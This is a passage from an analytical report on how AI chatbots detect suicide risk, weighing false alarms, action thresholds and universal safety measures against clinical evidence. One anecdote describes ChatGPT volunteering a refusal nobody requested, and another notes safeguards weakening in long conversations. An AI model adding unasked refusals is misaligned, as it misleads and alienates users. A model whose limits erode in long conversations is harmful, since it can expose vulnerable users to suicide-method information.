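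The Vancouver figures suggest that false alarms fall more heavily on people who write about dark subjects. They may also fall more heavily on people whose language or beliefs differ from those the developers had in mind. Tang and colleagues interviewed a woman who used ChatGPT as a spiritual guide. While she was discussing how to use a prayer in a ritual, it told her that it couldn't break curses for her, though she hadn't asked it to. She blamed assumptions built on Western norms.

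One anecdote can't establish a pattern, and the research on suicide risk helps little. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers eleven studies, none of which evaluated chatbots across cultures. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots, but only in English. Companies could check for a pattern by measuring specificity separately for each major language and dialect. Average specificity could be 99.9% even if it were only 99% for a small group, whose members would then get false alarms at ten times the average rate.

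### People who stop talking

Besides the people it flags, the system also harms people in crisis who say nothing because they fear what a flag will set off. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people hide suicidal thoughts specifically to avoid being hospitalized by force. Some avoid helplines for the same reason. Tang and colleagues interviewed one user who would hardly consider calling 988 because staff had checked her location in the past and a call might bring the police.

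Many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot seems to have no such power. A third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had chosen a chatbot because they feared being judged by other people, and a quarter because they did not want to be a burden. Drastic responses to flags could drive these people away.

Even a modest loss of trust could cancel out the benefit of a better classifier. In the example with a billion users, the classifier flags 1.35 million of the 1.5 million people in crisis and misses 150,000. If one in five of the 1.5 million stopped mentioning suicide, it would flag 1.08 million. That drop of 270,000 is larger than the number it originally missed. The number of false alarms would stay about the same. A test on labelled messages would not reveal the change, because people who stop mentioning suicide leave no message about it to label.

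The one-in-five figure is invented. These interviews and surveys are good evidence that the fear exists, but they can't show how many chatbot users would hold back because of it. To measure that, researchers would have to compare what people disclose before and after a company introduces alerts, or compare users who have alerts with users who don't.

Hiding the alerts from users would be a poor solution. One of the professionals in Tang and colleagues' study tells every patient at the start that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. Patients can then decide what to reveal. Users in the study also wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start. A warning might discourage some disclosures, but a user who first learns about the alerts when a parent responds to one may never confide in a chatbot again.

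### The case for accepting false alarms

Defenders of monitoring reply that a needless check-in is minor compared with a death. Lurye reports that officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with catching dozens of cases in which suicide or violence seemed imminent. Anne Costello, a school board member, argued that sometimes "you have to look at the trade for the greater good." OpenAI gave a similar reason for alerting parents even when it might be wrong.

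A mistaken alert can also do some good. A school counselor in Vancouver said that alerts give her a chance to meet and build relationships with students she doesn't know. One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he later thought it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, which made the advice much easier to follow.

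Other evidence also suggests that people flagged by mistake may still need help. The Norwegian adolescents whom Haghish and colleagues' model wrongly flagged were several times as likely as their classmates to later report a first suicide attempt. When clinicians followed up alerts in the Sona study, more than half of the people they assessed were not suicidal at the time but had had recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. Those alerts were false alarms if the aim was to detect present danger, but the people flagged may still have welcomed a clinician's call.

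This defense works well when a false alarm leads to a friendly conversation with a counselor. It is much weaker for the Tennessee girl who spent a night in a cell, or for any student in Polk County whom the authorities hospitalized without good reason. The officials' count of threats in Lawrence also omits how many of those students a teacher, friend or parent would have noticed anyway, and the defense depends on that comparison.

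## Which steps can rest on an alarm that is usually wrong?

A company can be right to act on an alarm that is usually wrong, if acting does enough good on the occasions when the alarm is right. Call the harm of acting needlessly C and the benefit of acting when the danger is real B. If the probability of real danger is p, acting brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when

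p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. In odds, the rule is simpler still: the odds of real danger must exceed C ÷ B.

Suppose a helpline number does 1,000 times as much good for someone who needs it as it does harm to someone who doesn't. The threshold is then 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If a needed police visit does only four times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 20%. The table adds two steps between these.

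| Step | Assumed B ÷ C | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | 1,000 | 0.1% | None |
| Human review | 100 | 1% | 7 |
| Alert to a relative | 20 | 5% | 33 |
| Police visit | 4 | 20% | 166 |

The ratios in the second column are judgments about how to weigh frightening a family or losing a user's trust against saving a life. Nobody has measured them, and reasonable people would choose other numbers. Offering a helpline needs no evidence from a detector because, at OpenAI's estimated weekly base rate, the average user's risk is already above the threshold. The language model that judged conversations in the Ash audit had a likelihood ratio of about 120 in a small random sample, which would be enough to justify alerting a relative but not sending the police.

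The last column also makes the drastic steps look more justified than they are, because it counts everyone who expresses a crisis as being in danger. A police visit makes sense only if the person is in danger now. In the Sona study, clinicians found current suicidal thoughts in none of the 21 people they assessed after conversation alerts. With so few assessments, the true share among the people they could reach might be as high as 13%, which is still below 20%.

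B is an average over everyone who is really in danger, including those the step doesn't help. If police visits help half as often as a company assumed, B halves and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. If a step helps nobody, no probability of danger is high enough to justify it. So two people who disagree about a threshold may disagree about values, such as how much privacy matters, or about whether the step works.

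Clinical researchers already set higher thresholds for riskier steps. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* sets a threshold of 50% probability of treatment-resistant illness for starting clozapine, a drug with rare but serious risks, and 10% for closer monitoring. By the rule above, these thresholds imply that the benefit of clozapine equals its harm and that the benefit of monitoring is nine times its harm.

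### When a flag is better than treating everyone alike

A company can also ignore its detector and take the same step for everyone or for no one. Researchers compare such policies by net benefit, which *Development and Validation of a Nonremission Risk Prediction Model in First-Episode Psychosis* defines as the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives. The weight is the odds at the action threshold, C ÷ B.

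The table uses the example of 1,000 imaginary users from the start of the report. The classifier flagged 40 of the 50 users in crisis and 95 of the other 950. Each number in the table is the count of users helped minus the weighted count of false alarms.

| Action threshold | Act on flags | Act for everyone | Act for no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 49 | 0 |
| 20% | 16 | −188 | 0 |
| 50% | −55 | −900 | 0 |

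The company should take the least disruptive step for every user, because this reaches the ten users the classifier missed and false alarms do almost no harm. For a step with a threshold of 20%, it should act only on flags. At 50%, it should do nothing, since only 30% of the flags are real. This detector is useful only for steps with a threshold between 1.2%, the probability that an unflagged user is in crisis, and 30%, the probability that a flagged user is (its PPV).

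The same pattern appears in real data. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* examined a model that predicted self-harm or suicide over 30 days among people prescribed treatment for opioid dependence. At thresholds up to 0.06%, screening everyone did as well as using the model. Above that, the model did better, but its net benefit was almost zero by 10%.

### The dispute over cheap steps

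Ronald Kessler, an epidemiologist who has helped build several prediction models, thinks critics judge them by the wrong standard. In *Suicide prediction models* (2019), he and his colleagues argue that a tool should be tied to a specific clinical decision and judged by its net benefit there, not by its sensitivity or PPV. A PPV of 1% may be high enough for some decisions but far too low for others.

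In *Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, Eric Ross and colleagues, including Kessler, calculated the minimum PPV a program would need to be cost-effective, meaning that each extra year of life in full health cost no more than $150,000. Every flagged patient would first have a short appointment costing $76.

| Step for flagged patients | Cost per patient | Assumed reduction in attempts | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
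|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and follow-up calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These thresholds hardly changed when the researchers halved or doubled the population's suicide rate, which is consistent with the rule because neither C nor B depends on the base rate. Effectiveness mattered much more. When they halved the assumed effect of each step, the PPVs needed for suicide attempts doubled, to 1.6% and 3.4%.

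Ross and colleagues, like Simon and colleagues, compare suicide prediction with the rest of medicine. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports an economic analysis in England, which found that a tool for people with severe mental illness could save money and slightly improve health if clinicians offered extra care above a 1% risk of suicide.

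A rough calculation suggests that some chatbot flags could come close to these thresholds. Lee, Jadhav and colleagues studied emergency patients with suicidal ideation, 2.7% to 4.7% of whom had a recorded attempt within 90 days. If 15% of a chatbot's flags were correct, and those users were at the same risk, about 0.4% to 0.7% of all flagged users would make an attempt within those 90 days. This is just short of the 0.8% that would justify follow-up calls, and the share over a full year would be higher. But chatbot users who mention suicide are probably at lower risk than these emergency patients.

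C in these calculations is mostly money. Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma because they had no data on them from primary care. A chatbot company would also have to include in C the loss of privacy and the risk that users stop confiding.

B is even less certain. The evidence that calls and therapy reduce attempts comes mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. When Ross and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that the same steps help people whom a model picks out from a general practice, so they thought large-scale use was premature and recommended pilot studies. Kessler and colleagues similarly concede that existing tools have little clinical value, may sometimes do more harm than good, and can't be judged fairly until there is better evidence about the help they would trigger.

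Matthew Large, the psychiatrist who led the pooled analysis of 37 studies, doubts that better evidence would make the tools useful. In *The role of prediction in suicide prevention*, Large (2018) repeats the argument he and Nielssen had made against risk groups, that burdensome steps need a high PPV and mild steps that work should go to everyone. Very few decisions would then depend on a person's risk category.

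His example is being male, which predicts suicide about as strongly as suicidal thoughts do. In many countries, men account for about 70% of suicides. Restricting men's drinking might well save lives, but most people would think it unfair to the vast majority of men, who will never die by suicide. Better access to health care would also help men, but nobody would seriously propose denying it to women.

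Large's argument is weakest where a step is effective but too expensive to give to everyone. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a model that could help choose which veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals receive months of intensive case management. The 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for an estimated 55% to 66% of the suicides. Offering the program to them would therefore reach about three times as many of the patients who would otherwise die by suicide as offering it to a random 20%. The researchers acknowledge that they had no evidence the extra care would save those patients.

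The two sides agree that current tools have little proven value and that coercive steps need far more certainty than the tools provide. They disagree mainly about helpful care that is scarce. Large's argument applies fully to a helpline number, because it isn't scarce. Kessler's argument is stronger for a clinician's phone call, which is scarce, provided that the call works.

### What happened when a health system acted on its flags

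The best field test is REACH VET, a program of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every month since 2017, it has run a prediction model on the department's patient records and flagged the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted suicide risk. That was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator notifies each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient to offer more support, such as a safety plan or closer follow-up.

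*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 173,313 patients. People enter the top 0.1% at an especially bad time, and many improve without any program. Comparing only the months before and after a flag would have been misleading, so the researchers also ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. They also followed patients just below the cutoff in both periods.

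The results for suicide attempts show how their method, called triple differences, works. During the program, the share of flagged patients with a documented attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before. Among patients just below the cutoff, it fell by 4 points, so the flagged group improved by 6 points more. In the earlier period, when there was no program, the falls were 7 and 3 points, a gap of 4. Only the remaining 2 points can be credited to REACH VET. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points.

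| Outcome over six months | Adjusted change associated with the program |
|---|---|
| Documented suicide attempt | 5 percentage points lower |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | 8 percentage points higher |
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient |
| Psychiatric admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient |
| Days with an emergency visit | 0.03 fewer per patient |
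| Outpatient mental health visits | No clear change |
| Death by suicide | No clear change |

The fall in attempts is encouraging, but its size is uncertain. Adjusting for age and sex alone more than doubled it, which is surprising, and the groups' earlier trends still differed slightly after all the comparisons. But staff who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide part of a real benefit. The program was also still getting started, with staff reaching only about a third of flagged patients in March 2017 and about 60% by December 2018.

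Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, studied deaths over a longer period and found no effect at 6, 12 or 24 months. The 24-month result is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. The 12-month confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 6%, although differences between the groups could have distorted that result. The researchers estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference within a year. They also suggest that the program may be less effective for the kinds of patients who die by suicide, who tend to be older and are more often men than those who survive an attempt.

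These patients easily qualified for help by Ross's standard. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, 0.28% of them died by suicide within six months, four times the 0.07% a year at which follow-up calls would be cost-effective. It is not known whether the help prevents deaths, and a more accurate model wouldn't settle that.

REACH VET also illustrates Large's point about deaths outside the flagged group. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports that the model had a PPV of 0.05% for suicide and missed 98.1% of suicides. Although the flagged patients accounted for 19 times their share of suicides, any program that flags one patient in 1,000 will miss most deaths. Even if clinicians had saved every flagged patient, suicides would have fallen by only about 2%.

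A randomized trial is more convincing than a comparison of records, and *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes one in the mental health clinics of three American health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics adopt the new practice at different times, in random order. Two of the three systems together treat about 110,000 patients a year, so the trial is better able to detect a change in attempts than in deaths.

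A chatbot company has less to work with than REACH VET, which had medical records and clinicians who could see the patient. If those clinicians' calls have not measurably reduced deaths, a company can't assume its alerts will.

### Checking before a costly step

A company can use its first flag only to decide whom to check further. The cheapest check is to have the chatbot ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 1,000 flagged users include 150 who are in crisis. If 70% of those in crisis say yes and 2% of the others do, the answers divide them as follows:

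| Answer | In crisis | Not in crisis | Share in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 105 | 17 | 86% |
| No | 45 | 833 | 5% |

The 70% and 2% are invented, but the pattern would hold as long as users answer reasonably honestly. A yes raises the probability enough to justify much stronger steps, but it confirms only that the user is having the thoughts. To learn whether the user is in danger now, the chatbot has to ask what they intend to do and when. After a no, the probability is still 5%, which is far above the threshold for showing a helpline number.

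Large gives a reason to expect more from questions than from forecasts. Some uncertainty comes from chance events, and no question can remove it. The rest comes from not knowing facts that already exist, as when a doctor doesn't know whether a patient has an infection before a blood test. Someone who has made a plan for tonight knows about it and may reveal it when asked. Large thinks clinicians can sometimes become highly certain from such particulars, even about a patient with few of the usual risk factors, though nobody knows how reliable these judgments are.

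Reading the whole conversation can also reveal facts that a single message leaves out. An earlier message may show that an alarming line belongs to a song, or that a question about homework follows weeks of despair. This places little burden on the user if software does the reading, since the company already holds the text.

Human review intrudes more on the user's privacy. It can remove many false alarms, as it did in the Ash audit, but a reviewer who only reads the conversation can't learn what the user never wrote, so it makes sense to ask the user first. In the example, reviewers would then read 122 conversations instead of 1,000, but would never see those of 45 users who were in crisis and said no. A company could miss fewer of these users by also reviewing conversations in which the user's denial doesn't fit the rest of what they wrote.

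Consent given in advance lowers the threshold by reducing C, though it doesn't make danger more probable. A mistaken alert does less harm to a user who chose the friend who receives it, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact allows, and who knows what it will contain. If a step's benefit was four times its harm and consent halved that harm, the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%. Consent may also increase B, because people can choose someone likely to help. None of this changes the threshold for users who never signed up.

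### A staged system in simulated conversations

Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system that checks its own flags before it changes a chatbot's reply. All but one of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company that developed it. The system has three stages:

1. A small classifier reads each message together with everything before it and flags possible self-harm or harm to others. The developers tuned it to miss as little as possible.
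2. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, reviews each flag. It dismisses figures of speech, academic discussion and past events with no sign of current risk.
3. If GPT-5-chat confirms the risk, the software gives the chatbot instructions for its reply. When the signs are ambiguous, these tell it to ask for clarification before going further.

The researchers generated 662 conversations between chatbots and a language model playing 200 patients. Five psychologists rated the conversations without knowing which had used the system. They counted an escalation as proper if the reply was clear, suited the level of risk and offered appropriate help. With the system, the estimated probability of a proper escalation rose from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. The gain for GPT-5-chat could be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Rapport ratings did not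 clearly change for GPT-5-chat and improved slightly for Qwen.

This is good evidence that extra instructions at the right moment improve what a chatbot writes to someone in crisis, but much weaker evidence about false alarms. The psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where they had found risk, so the 88.5% doesn't measure how the system treats harmless ones. About three-quarters of the conversations contained risk, compared with a small fraction of 1% on a general chatbot.

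The system raised no false alarms for self-harm in these conversations, but at most 376 of them were free of self-harm, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.8%. With that rate and a base rate of 0.15%, the PPV would be about 15%. On human-written Reddit posts about mental health, the first two stages had a specificity of 94%, which would give a PPV of about 2% at the same base rate.

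Areias and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also be more ambiguous or inconsistent than a model playing a patient. GPT-5-chat helped write the patients' backstories and also checked the flags, which may have made its task easier. Every conversation ended within 50 turns, and the system did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so the test can't show how it would handle months of messages like Adam Raine's. The researchers also did not test whether the system can distinguish a passing thought from an intention to act, which a company would need to know before alerting a relative or calling the police.

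The experiment compared the whole system with no system. It had no third group in which the chatbot received the same instructions in every conversation, whether or not the classifier had fired, so it can't show how much of the improvement required a detector.

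## What can a chatbot offer every user without predicting anything?

A universal response is any protection or offer of help that goes to every user, or to everyone who raises the subject of suicide, without sorting them by their predicted risk. A chatbot would be giving one if it received the same safety instructions in every conversation. The idea comes from psychiatrists who had concluded that they couldn't sort their own patients by risk.

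### Universal precautions

In infection control, hospital staff take the same precautions with every patient because they can't tell who carries a virus. Nielssen and colleagues propose the same approach to suicide. Having argued from Pokorny's results that risk groups are a poor basis for treatment, they list what services should provide to all patients instead:

- hospital wards designed to leave few opportunities for an attempt
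- treatment in the community during the weeks after a hospital stay
- safety planning in emergency departments
- prompt, individual treatment of psychiatric disorders, and help with problems that can change, such as substance use

Under this proposal, a hospital could not detain anyone because of a risk rating alone. Staff would need other grounds, such as the patient's inability to recognize that treatment might help. After a suicide, a court would ask whether the patient had received the accepted standard of care, not whether staff had foreseen the death.

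Spittal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. For everyone treated for self-harm, they want hospitals to assess and respond to the person's needs, treat the risk factors that can change, and provide proven aftercare. They add that hospitals should still weigh the benefits of each kind of aftercare against how intrusive and burdensome it is.

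Both proposals concern patients, whose risk is high even in the "low-risk" group. In a Danish study that Nielssen and colleagues cite, psychiatric inpatients died by suicide at 72 times the rate of the general population, so denying any of them effective help is hard to justify. Most chatbot users face far less risk, so this reason doesn't apply to them. But a chatbot can still offer everyone a mild, low-burden step without a forecast, which also follows from the low action threshold for a helpline number.

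### Where most of the deaths occur

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued more generally in 1985 that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk, as *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* explains.

Suppose that a million people face the risks found in the four-year study of the PHQ-9, with ten suicides per 3,000 people among the 1% who have suicidal thoughts nearly every day and one per 3,000 among the rest. About 33 of the 10,000 people in the high-risk group would die by suicide, as would about 330 of the other 990,000. A program that halved the deaths in the high-risk group would save about 17 people. A measure for everyone could save as many by preventing only 5% of all the deaths.

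Real data fit this pattern less well when risk is more concentrated. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (Turner, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swedish study that followed 48,649 people for 21 to 31 years after a hospital admission for a suicide attempt. About 84% had made a less lethal attempt. Only 10.5% of this group later died by suicide, compared with about 19% of the others, but the group accounted for 74% of the deaths. The pattern was weaker in a US Army study that Nielssen and colleagues discuss. The 5% of psychiatric admissions with the highest predicted risk accounted for slightly more than half of the suicides over the next year, so a policy that ignored risk would have lost more by doing so.

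Rose's argument shows where the deaths are, but a company still needs a measure that prevents them. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* finds that a small reduction in risk across the healthy population prevents more suicides than a reduction among people with mental illness. It adds that, in practice, this holds only if lowering risk is at least as feasible among healthy people as among those with mental illness. According to *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders*, Rose preferred the population approach but accepted that it was compatible with extra help for people at high risk.

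### A universal design for a chatbot

Applied to chatbots, the proposal has six parts. Four of them work without any trigger.

| Part | Trigger |
|---|---|
| No information about suicide methods | None |
| Help that is always visible | None |
| A safety plan that anyone can make | None |
| Limits that hold in long conversations | None |
| A direct, warm question about suicidal thoughts | Any mention of suicide |
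| Encouragement to contact someone the user trusts | Any mention of suicide |

If a chatbot withholds information about suicide methods from everyone, it doesn't have to judge who is telling the truth. Django Ellenhorn would have gained nothing by posing as a student. However, real students and crime writers also get vaguer answers. To limit this drawback, the rule has to cover only methods, so that the chatbot can still share harmless facts such as suicide statistics, which several cautious models withheld in the Ash researchers' test.

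The nearest clinical equivalent to withholding information is advice on keeping dangerous items out of reach. Teismann and colleagues consider this advice the minimum for emergency patients who have attempted suicide when there is no time for a full safety plan. They say staff should agree on the steps with the patient, because imposing them can damage trust. *Counseling on Access to Lethal Means-Emergency Department (CALM-ED)* found that such advice was feasible for patients with suicidal thoughts and that patients and families received it well, but its effect on what people did at home needs further study. Withholding information is probably weaker, since a determined user may find it elsewhere.

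Help that is always visible can reach people whose messages no classifier would recognize. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that users can open a directory of helplines at any time, even if they haven't seen the crisis banner. But someone who has never seen the banner may not know the directory exists. A permanent link in the app's menu would help them find it.

A chatbot can ask in plain words whether the user is thinking about suicide, and then follow up on the answer. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked, although many people fear that the question could plant the idea. This is reassuring, but none of the studies involved a chatbot that asks every time the subject comes up, so the review doesn't show whether repeating the question is safe.

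Teismann and colleagues report that many suicidal patients want someone to talk with them in detail about their thoughts, and recommend inviting the patient to tell the story of the crisis from its beginning. This usually takes about ten minutes. In one early study, suicidal thoughts declined more after this kind of interview than after a standard risk assessment. A chatbot could offer the same invitation, though much of the benefit may have come from the trained clinician.

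The chatbot and the user can then discuss what would help. Spittal and colleagues suggest that AI might be better at identifying the changeable problems in a person's life than at predicting suicide, partly because those problems are much more common than suicide. If a user says that debt or drinking is making things worse, the chatbot can help with that without estimating the user's risk of suicide.

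Unlike an alert, encouraging users to contact someone they trust lets them decide whom to tell and how much to say. This matters when a relative or partner is part of the problem, so the chatbot should ask who feels safe to talk to instead of recommending a parent or partner by default.

Finally, the chatbot's limits have to be the same at the five-hundredth message as at the first. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. One remedy is a separate program that checks each draft reply for information about suicide methods, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. This program is also a classifier, but it classifies the chatbot's words instead of the user's state of mind, so a reviewer can check its result by reading the reply. Testers can check the limits by making the same request at the start of a conversation and again after hundreds of messages.

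### Safety plans

A safety plan is a short list, in a person's own words, of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and steps that make their surroundings safer. People write it in advance because it is hard to think clearly in a crisis.

Anthropic offers Claude's users a plan built by Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. It takes about five minutes, requires no account and is available in nine languages. Koko does not see the user's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says the plan "can help anyone", especially people who have had suicidal thoughts, and advises making it in a steadier moment. That is a good reason to offer it to everyone, because a detector triggered by signs of crisis will usually suggest it at a worse time.

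The evidence for safety plans is strong in adults already known to be at risk. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* reports a pooled estimate that they reduce suicide attempts and deaths combined by 43% (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%). It describes the evidence in young people as more limited.

Barbara Stanley, who developed safety planning with Gregory Brown, led the best-known study of it, published in 2018. Her team compared veterans who received a safety plan and follow-up calls after an emergency visit with veterans who received usual care at other hospitals. Over six months, suicidal behavior was about 45% lower in the first group. That group also had twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment. The team did not assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals could explain part of the result.

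A later trial, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal intent in the past month. Half received a safety planning session in jail and the offer of calls from the same clinician after release. Among the 655 who were released, the rate of suicide events was 42% lower in the safety planning group (1.8 per person per year versus 3.1). These events included attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicide-related hospital stays.

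The plan didn't change how many people had any such event. About 45% of those with a plan had none, compared with 47% of those without one. The improvement came from fewer repeated events, especially among the people who had the most. Of those with a plan, 3.5% had ten or more events, compared with 8.6% of those without one. Suicidal thoughts did not clearly decrease. These results suggest that a plan helps people through recurring crises, which most chatbot users don't have.

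The Koko plan also lacks the clinician and the calls. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety plans appear to work better as part of a wider care program than alone. In the thesis *Digital Suicide Safety Plans*, Rainbow (2025) found that Australians who sought help online and used a digital plan had fewer suicidal thoughts and coped better after three months. But people often seek help at their worst moments and may improve without a plan. Stronger tests are only beginning. *Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents* registers one trial. A *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* randomized 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to a session by chat, a session in person or a self-guided plan. It was too small to establish which works best, and it used the self-guided plan as the control.

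### Asking everyone, and then helping

The ED-SAFE study, reported in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017), tested screening and help separately. At eight American emergency departments, it enrolled 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past week. The hospitals first gave their usual care, then asked every emergency patient about suicide, and finally added an intervention for those at risk. The intervention was a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan and up to seven short phone calls over the next year. The callers could also speak to the patient's relative or friend.

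| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made no clear difference. Patients made about 30% fewer attempts with the intervention than under usual care. The fall in the share who made any attempt is less certain, because its confidence interval runs from a 37% reduction to a 2% increase. This fall became clearer after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. Five patients died by suicide, far too few to show any effect on deaths.

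ED-SAFE suggests that asking people at known risk about suicide achieves little unless some help follows. It doesn't show that asking everyone is useless, because clinicians had already identified all the patients in the study as suicidal, and screening could tell the hospitals little about them. Screening would mainly benefit patients whose suicidal thoughts nobody had noticed, and the study did not follow those patients.

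The phone calls may have been the most important part. Only 37% of patients who took the first call said they had received a written safety plan in the hospital. About 61% of all patients in the last phase completed at least one call, and those who did usually completed about six. Staff also left messages and sent letters of concern to people they couldn't reach, and Miller and colleagues think these may have helped too.

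Other research on brief contact is encouraging but mixed. The World Health Organization ran a trial with 1,867 people in five countries. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* describes its program, in which staff saw people within three days of an emergency assessment and then kept in contact for 18 months. Fewer people died by suicide with the program than with usual care. But Miller and colleagues note that letters and postcards alone have had mixed results. *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment* found no benefit from a brief program for 159 adolescents who screened positive for suicide risk during emergency visits for other reasons.

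All these studies tested people at known risk, and humans provided most of the help, so the studies can't establish that a chatbot's offer would benefit its users in general. But even a very small benefit could justify something as quick as a safety plan. Suppose that a plan reduced anyone's chance of attempting suicide by 43%. Among patients like those in ED-SAFE's first phase, ten plans would spare one person an attempt. Miller and colleagues estimate that more than a million Americans, or about 0.3% of the population, attempt suicide each year. At that rate, sparing one person an attempt would take about 775 plans, or 65 hours of users' time. If the plan were only a tenth as effective, it would take about 650 hours, which is still little time to spend preventing a suicide attempt. If the plan had no effect on people outside a clinic, the time would be wasted.

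### Getting people to accept help online

Two trials tested whether a short message could persuade people to use a helpline. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied Koko's peer support app. A classifier flagged 1,580 of the 29,304 people who posted there as possibly in crisis, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. Everyone flagged saw a list of crisis services. Koko asked half of them how likely they were to use it, and only about one in five answered "very likely".

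The others in that half could choose a reason for their reluctance and read a brief reply. Those who feared that a call would bring the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases. When Koko contacted both groups again some hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the half that received this extra step. But only 41% of the participants answered, and Morris is a co-founder of Koko.

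The trial also shows why a company should keep offering help to people who say they don't need it. Of the 1,580 flagged users, 281 said they weren't in crisis and 264 said they had written about someone else. Among those who answered the follow-up, 41% of the first group and 48% of the second reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users were in crisis but denied it. Others may have wanted advice about a friend, which helplines also give.

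A Dutch trial modeled on this one had a less encouraging result. About 3,800 people a month take a test for suicidal thoughts on the website of the Netherlands' suicide prevention helpline. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, randomized 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to get in touch. One group read a message tailored to their reason for hesitating, and the other read general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later.

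At the end of the trial, everyone had to choose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline". About one in three people in each group chose the helpline, and that rate may be more useful to a designer than the comparison between the groups. Making the helpline one of only two choices may have increased helpline clicks more than any wording did. The people who finished had also volunteered for research, so they may have been more willing to click than other visitors, and clicking doesn't show that they called. People most often hesitated because they did not think their problems were serious enough. A chatbot that offers help to everyone can truthfully say that nobody has to be in crisis to use it.

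Some online programs offer help directly instead of referring people elsewhere. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* cites a trial with 2,452 adolescents in which one 20-to-30-minute online session worked better than a comparison session. The more effective session taught participants to plan rewarding activities to improve their mood, a technique called behavioral activation. A chatbot could offer something similar to users who are unhappy but have never mentioned suicide, though better mood in a trial is not evidence of fewer suicides.

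### Will people ignore it?

Rose foresaw that universal measures could do a great deal of good across a population and still offer little to each person who takes part. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that people may find such measures unrewarding and that public support may be weak. For example, almost everyone who sees a helpline message has no use for it that day.

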